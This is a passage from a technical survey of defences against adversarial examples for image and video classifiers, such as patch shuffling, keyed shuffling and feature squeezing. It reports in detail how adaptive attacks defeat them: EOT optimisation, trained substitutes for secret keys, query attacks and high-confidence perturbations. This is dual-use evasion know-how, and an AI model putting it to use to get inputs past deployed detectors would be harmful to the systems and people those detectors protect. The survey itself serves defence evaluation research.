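| FGSM | 55.7 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 99.4 |
| PGD | 10.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.0 | 91.1 | 95.2 | 72.7 |
| JSMA | 10.4 | 74.3 | 95.2 | 92.1 |

The two-classifier detector does better on every attack except FGSM. The researchers explain that FGSM is weak, so the two networks' outputs differ less. The plain classifier still labelled more than half of the FGSM images correctly, so failing to detect those does little harm. When the researchers trained the detector only on Carlini-Wagner examples, its accuracy was 96.1% on PGD and 94.0% on JSMA, but 55.3% on FGSM, where guessing would score 50%.

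Comparing only the two labels would already produce fairly few false alarms. The plain classifier gets 4.8% of clean images wrong and the keyed one 8.4%, so their labels can differ on at most 13.2% of clean images. ShuffleDetect flagged about a third of clean photographs, but it was tested on a harder dataset, with networks that had no special training.

The study does not report an attack designed to fool both classifiers at once. Such an attack would have to fool the keyed network, so the detector's security depends on how well the key protects that network.

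### Attacks on the keyed shuffle

AprilPyone and Kiya first tested attacks that try to guess the key or work around it. With M = 4, attacks that searched randomly for a working key succeeded on no more than 4.45% of images. A more systematic search starts with a random order, swaps two positions at a time and keeps each swap that makes the network more accurate. Attacks using this search had a success rate of 3.70%. When the attacker trained a substitute network with a different key and transferred its perturbations, 5.07% succeeded.

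EOT over 30 guessed keys succeeded only 1.70% of the time, although EOT nearly always defeats temporal shuffling on I3D. It works against temporal shuffling because the attacker averages over the same kinds of order that the defender will draw. A keyed shuffle uses a single secret order, which is almost certainly not among the 30 that the attacker tries.

Query attacks are far more effective. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested a system that applies the correct key to every image it receives, as a self-driving car would. Three query attacks succeeded on 98.86% to 99.90% of images, about as often as against an undefended network. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the system applies it. A fixed order also helps the attacker by giving the same answer to repeated queries, whereas random shuffling makes the answers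 vary. AprilPyone and Kiya, who wrote the paper, had previously reported low success rates for query attacks, but in those tests the attacker's queries went through the attacker's own, wrong key.

In the published version of the follow-up, Aprilpyone and Kiya (2021) acknowledge this weakness and limit their query tests to services whose users must supply the key themselves. That restriction protects the system from outsiders, but any user with the key could attack it or pass the key on. Aprilpyone and Kiya confirm that all attacks succeed when the attacker has the correct key.

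Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the defence without knowing the key or querying the defended system. They kept to the defence's original assumptions, under which the attacker has the weights and training data. They trained their own larger network with 4-by-4 keyed shuffling, which reached about 97% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then froze its weights and trained a small substitute for the secret shuffle, which only had to make the frozen network classify ordinary images correctly. Perturbations of at most 8/255, computed through the substitute, reduced the real system's accuracy to 0%.

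A shuffle is especially easy to replace because it is linear, so Rusu and colleagues needed only a single linear layer. For a block of 48 values, a general linear map has 2,304 adjustable numbers, and an attacker can use gradients to improve them all at once, which is a much stronger search than swapping positions one pair at a time. The substitute doesn't have to match the key or even be a permutation, as long as the network responds similarly enough through it for the attack to carry over. Taran and colleagues had already warned that an attacker who sees the shuffled output could discover the key or train a replacement for the shuffle, and Rusu and colleagues showed that the attacker does not need to see that output.

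They also tested perturbations computed on other networks. Accuracy stayed at or above 69% under each of four attacks computed on an ordinary network, but fell to 27.7% under one computed on an adversarially trained network. AprilPyone and Kiya's transfer test, in which 5.07% of attacks succeeded, therefore greatly understated the risk. One possible reason is that the key hides only the detail within blocks. Each block's average brightness is the same under any key, so a perturbation that brightens or darkens whole blocks reaches the keyed network unchanged. Neither group tested this explanation.

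### Several keys and other transformations

AprilPyone and Kiya responded to query attacks with an ensemble of nine networks, each with its own key. One network uses 16-by-16 blocks and supplies the probabilities that users see. The other eight use 2-by-2 blocks, and a majority vote of all nine decides the final label. Clean accuracy was 95.56%, and the three query attacks succeeded on 8.90%, 1.73% and 0.82% of images.

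Much of this protection comes from showing users probabilities that reveal little about the vote. When all nine networks used 2-by-2 blocks, the strongest attack succeeded 58.33% of the time. All three attacks rely on the probabilities, so the results do not cover attacks that use only the final label, which comes from the vote. The study also did not test attackers who have the weights. The ensemble looks weak against them because eight of its keys come from the smallest set of possible orders, and attackers could apply Rusu and colleagues' method to each network.

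*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) extends the idea to vision transformers, combining several keyed models and adding randomness. The randomness should make an attacker's queries less informative, but it also restores the conditions under which EOT works, because the attacker can average over the ensemble's random choices.

Rusu and colleagues proposed a different transformation, LINAC, which fits a small neural network to each image, starting from a secret random seed, and gives the classifier that network's internal activations instead of the pixels. Because this transformation is not linear, a simple substitute imitates it less well. Accuracy was 93.08% on clean images, and the strongest attack based on a substitute reduced it to 35.32% with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The researchers do not claim that LINAC is robust, and a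 better attack could lower that figure.

### Does the secrecy of the key suffice?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) applies this principle to its keyed detector. AprilPyone and Kiya also follow it. They publish the method, assume the attacker has the weights, and say that nobody can extract the key from the model or the training data.

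Block-wise shuffling does not meet the standard. Rusu and colleagues used the weights and training data to obtain a working substitute for the key, which is all an attacker needs. Keeping the weights secret as well would stop that attack, but the defence would then depend on hiding the model. Query attacks would still work wherever the system applies the key and returns probabilities. If the key leaks, the defender also has to retrain the network with a new one, which is expensive.

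The number of possible keys is a poor measure of security. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), which uses similar transformations to stop people from using stolen models, argues that a search may miss the correct key because the attacker doesn't know how accurate the model would be with it. But an attacker who only wants adversarial examples can stop at any key that works well enough. Simple substitution ciphers have 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but puzzle solvers break them by hand because partly correct guesses produce partly readable text.

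AprilPyone and Kiya's own results also support this. Besides shuffling, they tested two transformations that alter half of the values in each block, and the key determines which half. One inverts the values, so that dark becomes bright, and the other replaces them using a table. With M = 4, both have about 3.2 × 10¹³ keys, but attacks based on the swapping search succeeded on 77.76% of images for inversion and only 3.27% for replacement.

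*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) makes a more modest claim for its secret key, which shuffles a network's internal channels to protect its weights from tampering. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper claims only that the key makes targeted attacks harder, not that it provides cryptographic secrecy. A stronger claim would need a proof that defeating the defence is as hard as a recognised computational problem. Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that such defences can exist, but describe building one for image classification as an open problem.

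## Attacks with larger perturbation budgets

An attacker can get past a shuffling defence without knowing that it exists. Shuffling weakens most perturbations, but if a perturbation raises a wrong label's score far enough above the correct label's, the model may still output the wrong label after shuffling removes most of the perturbation's effect. Many attacks in the main experiments had small perturbation budgets or stopped as soon as they reached a wrong label, so those experiments are a weak test of the defence against stronger perturbations.

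### A linear model of survival

A hypothetical linear model illustrates the argument. Suppose a network chooses between the correct label and one wrong label, and the correct label's score leads by M on the clean input. A perturbation with budget ε reduces this lead by εG, where G is the reduction per unit of budget. The attack succeeds when ε is greater than M/G.

After a shuffle, a fraction ρ of the clean lead M and a fraction τ of the shift εG remain, so the correct label leads by ρM − τεG. The attack survives the shuffle if this lead is negative, which happens when the budget ε exceeds ρM/(τG). If the budget is below this limit but large enough to fool the network on the original input, shuffling restores the correct label and the detector flags the input. Above the limit, the network outputs the wrong label both before and after shuffling, so the detector finds no disagreement.

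With M = 4, G = 4 for each 1/255 of budget, ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.2, the limits are 1/255 and 4/255.

| Budget | Correct label's lead before the shuffle | Lead after the shuffle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 4 | 3.2 | Not flagged |
| 2/255 | −4 | 1.6 | Attack detected |
| 4/255 | −12 | 0 | Upper limit |
| 8/255 | −28 | −3.2 | Attack missed |

The upper limit is ρ/τ times the lower one, here four times, whatever the values of M and G. A finer shuffle therefore widens the range only if it reduces τ by a larger factor than it reduces ρ. If ρ is no greater than τ, the detector doesn't work at any budget.

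Real networks differ from the model. They have many labels, and a shuffled adversarial example often gets a third label, which also counts as a disagreement. Both ρ and τ vary between images and permutations, so the detection rate should fall gradually as the budget grows. Most importantly, τ depends on the kind of perturbation. A perturbation that is the same in every frame of a video may lose almost none of its effect when the frames are shuffled. An attacker can also raise τ by optimising the perturbation over many shuffles, but this section considers only attackers who raise ε.

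### The budgets in the shuffling experiments

Chitic and colleagues tested each attack at only one perturbation budget, so their results do not show how detection changes as a given attack grows stronger. No later study of a shuffling detector appears to have varied the budget.

Comparing the attacks does not fill this gap, because a budget only limits the maximum perturbation. ShuffleDetect caught 94.5% of the untargeted evolutionary examples at 8/255, but only 83.8% of the untargeted BIM examples at 1/255. Evolutionary search uses its budget inefficiently because it has no gradient to guide it. The L2 version of PGD was the hardest attack to detect, at 79.0%, even though its limit, spread evenly over the image, allows each pixel value to change by only about two thirds of one level out of 255.

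The same group used targeted BIM on the same ten networks at two budgets, which allows a rough comparison. With 56-pixel patches, the target label survived 0.4% of shuffles at 1/255 and 14.1% at 8/255. The budget may not explain the whole difference, because the 8/255 figure comes from the earlier patch-size experiment, which kept only very confident examples and used one permutation. The increase is still in the direction the model predicts.

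Hwang and colleagues tested larger budgets directly on video. They repeated their I-FGSM attack at 8/255 and 16/255, keeping the defence settings they had chosen at 4/255. The table gives the percentage of attacked videos that the network labelled correctly.

| Network | Defence | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Temporal shuffling | 94.1 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 60.1 | 46.4 | 32.2 |
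| | Both | 96.2 | 94.9 | 92.8 |
| SlowFast | Temporal shuffling | 89.1 | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 51.5 | 36.3 | 24.5 |
| | Both | 90.2 | 87.3 | 83.6 |
| ir-CSN | Temporal shuffling | 70.3 | 62.2 | 49.6 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 67.6 | 52.8 | 40.7 |
| | Both | 78.8 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
| X3D | Temporal shuffling | 37.6 | 21.1 | 10.3 |
| | Denoised smoothing | 74.4 | 64.4 | 54.1 |
| | Both | 76.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 |

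On I3D and SlowFast, temporal shuffling loses only about five percentage points when the perturbation budget is quadrupled, while denoised smoothing loses 27 or more. In the model, this means τ must be very small for most videos on these networks. I-FGSM optimises the extra budget for the original frame order too, so a larger perturbation depends on that order just as a smaller one does. Increasing the budget is therefore a poor strategy against shuffling on these two networks.

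The larger-budget attack works much better on the other two networks. Accuracy with shuffling falls by about 21 points on ir-CSN and to about a quarter of its earlier value on X3D. Shuffling was also weakest on these networks at 4/255, as the model would suggest, because a larger τ both weakens the defence at a given budget and lowers the budget at which it fails.

These recovery figures also give the minimum share of attacked videos that a detector would catch if it flagged every video whose label changes. At 16/255, that minimum is 88.9% on I3D but only 8.7% on X3D.

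Hwang and colleagues also doubled the budget of the one-frame attack, from 8/255 to 16/255. Accuracy with shuffling changed by half a point or less on every network, and accuracy with randomized or denoised smoothing also changed by no more than half a point. The attack probably gained little from the larger budget, so this result is not good evidence that shuffling withstands a stronger one-frame attack.

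### Feature squeezing under stronger attacks

Feature squeezing is the closest measured case for detectors. It reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it, then compares the network's probabilities before and after. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 2. When several transformations run in parallel, the detector uses the largest score.

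Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked this detector without using any knowledge of it to design their perturbations. They took 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and strengthened existing attacks until they succeeded, which meant both fooling the network and escaping the detector.

On CIFAR-10, the untargeted I-FGSM attack reached a 100% success rate when ε was raised from about 2/255, the value in the original squeezing experiments, to about 18/255. The targeted versions needed about 76/255 to reach the same rate.

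For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they raised the confidence parameter, κ, which sets the target lead of the wrong label's logit over all the others. With κ = 0, the attack can stop increasing the lead once the wrong label is in front, whereas with κ = 50 it continues until the lead is 50, which requires a larger perturbation. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with success rates in percent and the average largest change to any pixel value in units of 1/255.

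| κ | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: largest change | Least likely label as target: success | Least likely label as target: largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 30 | 78 | 19 | 6 | 24 |
| 50 | 96 | 33 | 94 | 46 |
| 70 | 100 | 62 | 100 | 103 |

Assuming every perturbation fooled the network, the detection rate for the untargeted attack fell from 68% at κ = 10 to zero at κ = 70. These perturbations are less crude than the largest pixel change suggests, because most pixels change much less. At κ = 50, the root-mean-square change for the untargeted attack is about 6.5 levels out of 255.

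An attack's success also depends on how the perturbation is spread across pixels. Sharma and Chen tested EAD, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of all pixel changes, which tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer pixels. On MNIST with κ = 20, untargeted EAD succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 15% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

High-confidence examples are hard to distinguish by confidence alone. A lead of 10 already gives the target label a probability above 99.9% on a ten-class network, so raising κ to 50 barely changes the probability. The larger lead helps the attack when a transformation removes part of it. In the linear model, an attack with a lead of κ produces a shift of M + κ and survives if τ(M + κ) > ρM. With the numbers above, κ must exceed 12.

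### How far the result carries over to shuffling

Squeezing and shuffling detectors both assume that the attacker's label will not survive a transformation. On CIFAR-10, the conditions for evading them are also similar. *Feature Squeezing* uses a detection threshold of 1.14. If the network is almost certain of the attacker's label before squeezing, the score is twice the drop in that label's probability, so the attack goes undetected if the label keeps a probability of at least 43%. In most cases, the label only has to remain the top one, which is also what an attack needs in each shuffled copy.

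However, the two transformations weaken perturbations differently. Squeezing colour depth to 5 bits leaves 32 levels about 8 units apart on the usual 0–255 scale, so rounding can erase a change of a few units but not a much larger one. Shuffling only rearranges a perturbation, and the I3D results show that a perturbation can grow without depending any less on its original arrangement.

Chitic and colleagues ran both detectors on untargeted adversarial photographs that the evolutionary attack had made with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Feature squeezing caught 40.6% of them and ShuffleDetect caught 94.5%.

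Perturbation size does not fully explain the failures of feature squeezing either. On CIFAR-10, its combined detector caught 20.8% of FGSM examples and 55% of BIM examples, but 98% to 100% of those from the L2 and L∞ Carlini-Wagner attacks. *Feature Squeezing* suggests that FGSM and BIM are harder to detect because they make larger perturbations. This fits FGSM, but the BIM perturbations were smaller on average than those of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack in both L2 and L∞ norm. The FGSM and BIM attacks were untargeted and the Carlini-Wagner attacks were targeted, which may account for part of the gap, as it does for ShuffleDetect.

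Sharma and Chen's result is a good reason to expect that high-confidence attacks would lower ShuffleDetect's detection rate, but it does not show by how much. Chitic and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack only with their software's default settings. Two simple tests would be to repeat that attack with κ at 10, 30 and 50, and to run BIM at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

### Whether a larger change is easier to catch

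Defenders can reply that a larger perturbation is easier for a person to see or for another detector to catch. *Feature Squeezing* makes the first argument with an experiment on MNIST. It uses an adaptive attack from *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), which adds the detector's score to the loss that the attack minimises. Sharma and Chen instead made ordinary attacks stronger. With no limit on the perturbation, the untargeted adaptive attack succeeded on 68% of images, but many of the altered images looked obviously suspicious. When the researchers clipped the perturbations to 0.3 of the pixel range, about 76/255, the success rate fell to 1%.

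That experiment favours the defender in two ways. Clipping a finished perturbation damages it, so an attack optimised within the limit from the start might do better. The digits are also almost pure black and white, so the detector can reduce each pixel to one bit and erase even large changes. Colour photographs lose too much detail when reduced this far.

The argument from visibility is weaker for photographs. Sharma and Chen's untargeted I-FGSM attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10 at about 18/255. They describe the distortion in such images as minimal, but they judged this from sample images and did not test human observers. They accept that I-FGSM visibly distorts the MNIST digits, where it needed changes of up to 0.9 of the full range. Even visible distortion protects a system only if someone looks at its inputs.

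The second argument, that other methods can catch larger changes, has better support. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and tests it on CIFAR-10 at ten budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, or roughly 3/255 to 26/255. The detector's score combines two components. As the budget grew, the combined score generally separated clean and adversarial images better, but one of the components often did worse. The attacks in this test were not adaptive.

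Combining temporal shuffling with a denoiser still helps at larger budgets when shuffling alone is weak. On X3D at 16/255, the two together reach 68.4% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for the denoiser alone. On SlowFast, where shuffling is already strong, adding the denoiser slightly lowers accuracy.

A defender can also make the transformation stronger. *VALD* (2026), a defence for models that process both images and text, compares model outputs across transformed images. In its tests, stronger JPEG compression and blur improved robustness. Against a mixture of attacks, VALD's advantage over an earlier defence, SmoothVLM, grew from 4% at ε = 16 to 5% at ε = 24. For shuffling, a stronger transformation means smaller patches, but in the patch-size experiment, shrinking the patches quickly led the model to mislabel clean photographs too.

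### Localized attacks

Some attacks change only a small region of the image but can change each pixel in it by any amount. In the physical world, such an attack can take the form of a sticker, a printed pattern on clothing or a projected image. If the region fits inside one patch of the shuffling grid, shuffling moves it intact.

In the linear model, τ is then close to 1 while ρ is still below 1, because the shuffle breaks up the rest of the image. With ρ = 0.8 and τ = 1, any perturbation that fools the network on the original image would also fool it after shuffling. Shuffling would even help the attacker, because it weakens the evidence for the correct label more than the evidence for the wrong one.

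Whether a perturbed region fits inside one patch depends on its size and position. On a 224-pixel image with 56-pixel patches, a randomly placed square 22 pixels wide, about 1% of the image's area, fits inside one patch about 48% of the time. A square 50 pixels wide, about 5% of the area, fits less than 3% of the time, and the grid usually cuts it into two or four pieces. An attacker who ignores the defence may therefore lose part of a larger pattern by chance, but one who knows the grid and can choose the location can avoid the cuts.

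A pattern can stop working when it moves, even if it stays intact. The one-frame attack on video is localized in time, yet shuffling defeats it on three of the four networks. This result may not apply to printed patterns, because temporal shuffling sometimes drops the altered frame and the attack's pixel changes are limited. A printed pattern also has to work from different angles and positions, so an attacker would normally design it to depend less on its location. None of the eight attacks in the ShuffleDetect study was localized, so the detector's performance against localized attacks remains unmeasured.

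*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* cites earlier evidence that shifting a localized pattern relative to a vision transformer's token grid greatly weakens it. ShuffleDetect's 56-pixel patches do not align with a 16-pixel token grid, so shuffling them might disrupt some localized attacks on transformers by accident.

Limits on magnitude also strongly affect how often attacks succeed. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a localized attack on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The attack succeeded no more than 8.2% of the time when each pixel in the region could move at most 0.05 from its starting value, and 97% of the time when the limit was 0.1. This experiment did not involve shuffling, but it shows that testing at a single budget can be misleading.

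Detectors of localized attacks usually look for the region itself. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, use the fact that such regions tend to produce dense clusters of strong activity in a network's early layers. Their detector works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network's first convolutional layer and add up the outputs at each location, which gives a map of activity.
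2. Make several black-and-white versions of the map, each marking the locations whose activity exceeds a different fraction of the maximum.
3. Group the marked locations in each version into clusters, then record the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, how much that distance varies and the number of marked locations.
4. Give these measurements to a small neural network, which decides whether the image contains an attack.

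The detector uses many thresholds, which makes it harder to evade than a detector with a single fixed threshold that an attacker could aim to stay below. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 96.64% for image classification and 86.13% for object detection, however many adversarial regions the image contains.

Jedi masks regions with unusually high entropy, meaning that their pixel values are unusually varied. NAPGuard trains an object detector to find adversarial regions directly. Themis covers suspicious areas one at a time and checks whether the network's output changes. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) selects some of a vision transformer's tokens and applies random transformations to them.

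ViP, another defence for vision transformers, is the closest to ShuffleDetect, because it also compares predictions on several altered copies of the image. It masks a different part of the image in each copy, so that at least one copy hides the whole adversarial region. It flags the image if any two predictions disagree, and it can recover the label by majority vote. Masking gives ViP a formal guarantee for regions of a known size, which shuffling cannot offer because every shuffled copy still contains the adversarial region.

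## Attackers who know the input will be shuffled

An adaptive attacker knows the network's parameters, the patch size or the furthest distance a frame can move, the number of shuffled copies, and the rule that combines their labels. The attacker does not know which random orders the defender will draw for a given input. Shuffling therefore protects against this attacker only if no perturbation within the budget works in most orders. In the one direct test, on video, nearly every clip had a perturbation that did.

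### Optimising over random orders

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the loss on the original input with the average loss over random shuffles. Against a recovery defence, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise E_σ[J(P_σ(x + δ), y)], with no value of δ larger than ε in size.

Here P_σ is the shuffle that uses order σ, and E_σ is the average over all the orders the defender might draw. At each step, the attacker draws a few random orders, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients, and moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the average loss.

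Some defences obstruct this calculation. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and attackers have to approximate it. A shuffle only moves values, so attackers can calculate its gradient exactly. They compute the gradient for the shuffled input and put each number back where its pixel came from. They can also handle the copied frames in temporal shuffling. In the ten-frame example given earlier, frame 5 appears twice, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at both positions, and frame 1 is missing, so its gradient for that shuffle is zero. The randomness of the order is the only remaining obstacle.

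A linear model shows the kind of perturbation EOT should find. Suppose a wrong label's lead over the correct one changes by w·P_σδ, and the defender shuffles the patches uniformly at random. The average weight on a perturbed pixel is then the mean of the weights at the corresponding place in every patch. The attacker should match the sign of that mean, which is the same for every patch. The best perturbation is therefore one tile repeated across the image, which shuffling leaves unchanged. For fully shuffled video, the same argument gives an identical perturbation in every frame.

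With 56-pixel patches, an attacker who repeats a tile can choose only 9,408 values instead of 150,528. If the weights at the 16 positions all have the same size and unrelated signs, the tile has only about a fifth of the effect of an unrestricted perturbation with the same budget. This loss is smaller when the weights are more alike across positions. A real network's response also depends on the image content under the perturbation, so the best perturbation may not be an exact tile.

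### Recovery and detection require different attacks

Against a defence that tries to recover the correct label, the attacker succeeds if the combined output of the copies is any wrong label. The copies don't have to agree with each other. If ten copies vote and the correct label gets three votes, four votes for one wrong label are enough, however the other three are split among the remaining labels.

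A detector sets a stricter condition, because the unshuffled input and most of its shuffled copies must all get the same wrong label. The attacker can choose a wrong label t and minimise

J(x + δ, t) + λ·E_σ[J(P_σ(x + δ), t)],

where λ sets how much weight the shuffled copies receive. At its 51% threshold, ShuffleDetect passes an image if at least 50 of its 100 copies keep the original label. An adversarial example whose label survives 60% of random orders would pass about 98% of the time, and one whose label survives 40% would pass about 3% of the time. The attacker therefore does not need to win in every order, and a loss that ignores copies already won by a comfortable margin would avoid wasting the budget on them.

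The choice of t also matters. Shuffling a clean photograph changes its label about a third of the time, and some wrong labels probably come up more often than others. An attacker could shuffle the clean image many times and use the most common wrong label as t, since some of the shuffled copies would already have that label. Nobody appears to have tried this against a shuffling detector.

### The direct test on video

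Hwang and colleagues combined I-FGSM with EOT, and the first and revised versions of their paper report opposite results. Accuracy under this attack ranges from 52.2% to 97.6% in the first version (December 2021) and from 0.6% to 6.2% in the revised version (December 2023). The table shows both sets of results, in percent, alongside the revised paper's other results. The budget is 4/255.

| Test | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
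|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, clean videos | 97.7 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| Shuffling, I-FGSM without EOT | 94.1 | 89.1 | 70.3 | 37.6 |
| Shuffling, I-FGSM with EOT (first version) | 97.6 | 94.8 | 74.3 | 52.2 |
| Shuffling, I-FGSM with EOT (revised version) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| No defence, I-FGSM | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |

The first version's results already suggested that the optimisation behind its adaptive attack had failed. An attacker who knows about the shuffle can still run the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as well. In the first version, the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one on all four networks. On I3D, it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points compared with clean videos. The revised results confirm that much stronger perturbations exist within the same budget.

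Shuffling provides essentially no protection against the stronger attack. Accuracy is about as low as on an undefended network under ordinary I-FGSM, and slightly lower on ir-CSN and X3D. Adding randomized or denoised smoothing doesn't help, since accuracy is still between 0.6% and 6.4%. Hwang and colleagues now write that defending against I-FGSM with EOT "remains challenging". They do not explain why the figures changed or state how many orders the attack sampled at each step.

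The first version argued that there are too many possible orders for an attacker to cover. But EOT estimates an average, and the error of that estimate depends on how much the gradients vary and how many orders the attacker samples, not on how many orders exist.

The number of orders is also smaller than it seems. On I3D, temporal shuffling fills a clip with eight runs of four frames. Six of the runs can each start in six places and the other two can each start in three, which makes 3² × 6⁶, or 419,904, possible clips. Each run's starting place is independent of the others, so an attacker who samples 30 orders will see almost every starting place for every run. SlowFast's settings allow about 1.1 billion clips and X3D's about 6.6 × 10¹⁸, yet the attack works on those networks too.

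### More restricted video attacks

Hwang and colleagues also added EOT to the flickering attack and the one-frame attack, and shuffling was much more effective against these. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack and defence | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering, no defence | 29.3 | 36.1 | 31.9 | 36.7 |
| Flickering, shuffling | 82.8 | 80.4 | 71.2 | 73.3 |
| Flickering with EOT, shuffling | 59.2 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
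| One frame, no defence | 0.4 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| One frame, shuffling | 97.7 | 95.4 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| One frame with EOT, shuffling | 96.9 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 16.9 |

With EOT, the flickering attack removes somewhat less than half of the accuracy that shuffling had restored. This attack applies only one colour change per frame, so it can adjust 96 numbers in a 32-frame clip, whereas I-FGSM can adjust millions. It therefore has far fewer possible patterns in which to find one that works in many shuffled orders.

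A different problem limits the one-frame attack on I3D, where the shuffle never moves a frame from one influential position to another. An adaptive attacker could instead perturb a frame between two influential positions, but based on the algorithm's probabilities, that frame would reach one of them in only about 31% of copies. With ten copies, about seven would be largely unaffected. X3D lacks this protection because its perturbations transfer between positions, and its accuracy falls to 16.9%.

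Shuffling is clearly better than smoothing against the one-frame attack with EOT on three of the networks. Denoised smoothing alone reaches at most 9.9% on any network. Shuffling's advantage matters only if something prevents the attacker from altering the other frames, because an attacker who can alter the whole video will choose I-FGSM with EOT.

### How a weak EOT attack can mislead

Randomised defences have produced misleading results before. The best-documented case is Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), introduced by Raff and colleagues in 2019. It applies randomly chosen image transformations, such as noise, blur, compression and zooming, in random order. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

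They had tested an adaptive attack but no black-box attacks. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the adaptive attack combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a transformation that has no useful gradient with a network trained to imitate it.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that BPDA's imitation of the transformations was the attack's weak point. They rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 52.3% under the attack with BPDA, but 25.2% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed and BPDA only for the rest. Even treating the transformations as having no effect on the gradient worked better than BPDA, leaving 36.5% accuracy.

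One reason was that the imitation networks could move information by only about 11 pixels, so they could not reproduce a crop that shifts the image further. They would also fail on a patch shuffle, because a patch moves by at least its own width. An attacker does not need them against a shuffling defence, since the exact gradient is available.

Sitawarin and colleagues then studied randomness separately by building a defence from only differentiable transformations and tuning it to be as robust as possible. It averages the network's probabilities over many transformed copies of the input, much as a temporal shuffling ensemble might. The table gives its accuracy in percent under several attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and they combined it with EOT.

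| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Standard EOT | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Their improved attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

On Imagenette, the standard EOT attack made the defence look almost twice as robust as an adversarially trained network, which reached 37.1%. The defence was far less robust under the improved attack. On CIFAR-10, standard EOT came within four points of the improved attack, so a test on small images might not have revealed the problem.

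AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. That is sensible for a fixed network, but with a random defence the mistake may be due to one lucky draw. The attacker needs a perturbation that works on average, so it should keep optimising after the first mistake.

### Noise in the gradient

The attacker's main difficulty is that the gradient changes with each random shuffle. Suppose that one pixel's gradient always has the same size but matches the sign of the true average gradient only 55% of the time. Averaging over ten shuffles gives the correct sign about 62% of the time, 100 shuffles about 84%, and 1,000 shuffles 99.9%. With too few shuffles, many signs are close to random, and a perturbation with random signs does very little harm. This may have happened in the first EOT test on video, but the published figures cannot confirm it.

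Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks with less variable gradients were stronger, and they made three changes to standard EOT:

1. They averaged the raw scores of the copies first and computed the loss from the average. Their loss is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. Standard EOT instead computes a separate loss for each copy and averages the losses.
2. They gave more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, which carry values past a block of layers unchanged. These gradients tend to transfer better between networks.
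3. They used an optimiser with several kinds of momentum, which adds fading averages of earlier gradients to the current one. Orders sampled in earlier steps therefore continue to influence the attack.

The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, helps to explain the first change. Its gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is that label's probability. A copy that is already misclassified, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99, while a copy that is still classified correctly, with p = 0.999, contributes 0.001. The gradient in standard EOT therefore comes almost entirely from copies that are already misclassified. A loss based on raw scores avoids this imbalance.

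All three changes mattered. The new optimiser without the new loss left accuracy at 23%, and the new loss and skip-connection weighting without momentum left it at 51%. The attack also needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten steps usually come close to the best known result on a fixed network. Hwang and colleagues used 30 steps for ordinary I-FGSM.

No study has measured how much gradients vary between shuffles. The video results suggest that attackers can cope with the variation from temporal shuffling, at least when frames move only locally. Patch shuffling may be harder to attack because it changes the surroundings of every patch. But convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so gradients well inside a patch may remain similar wherever the patch lands.

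### Fixed and fresh permutations in ShuffleDetect

Chitic and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. All eight of their attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Their suggestions for further work concern other datasets and patch sizes.

They acknowledge that reusing one set of permutations, as they did in their tests, is a "possible security leak", and their paper prints all 100. A detector deployed with that exact list would have no randomness. An attacker could compute the gradient for all 100 shuffled copies at every step, without sampling, and could concentrate on whichever 50 permutations were easiest to survive.

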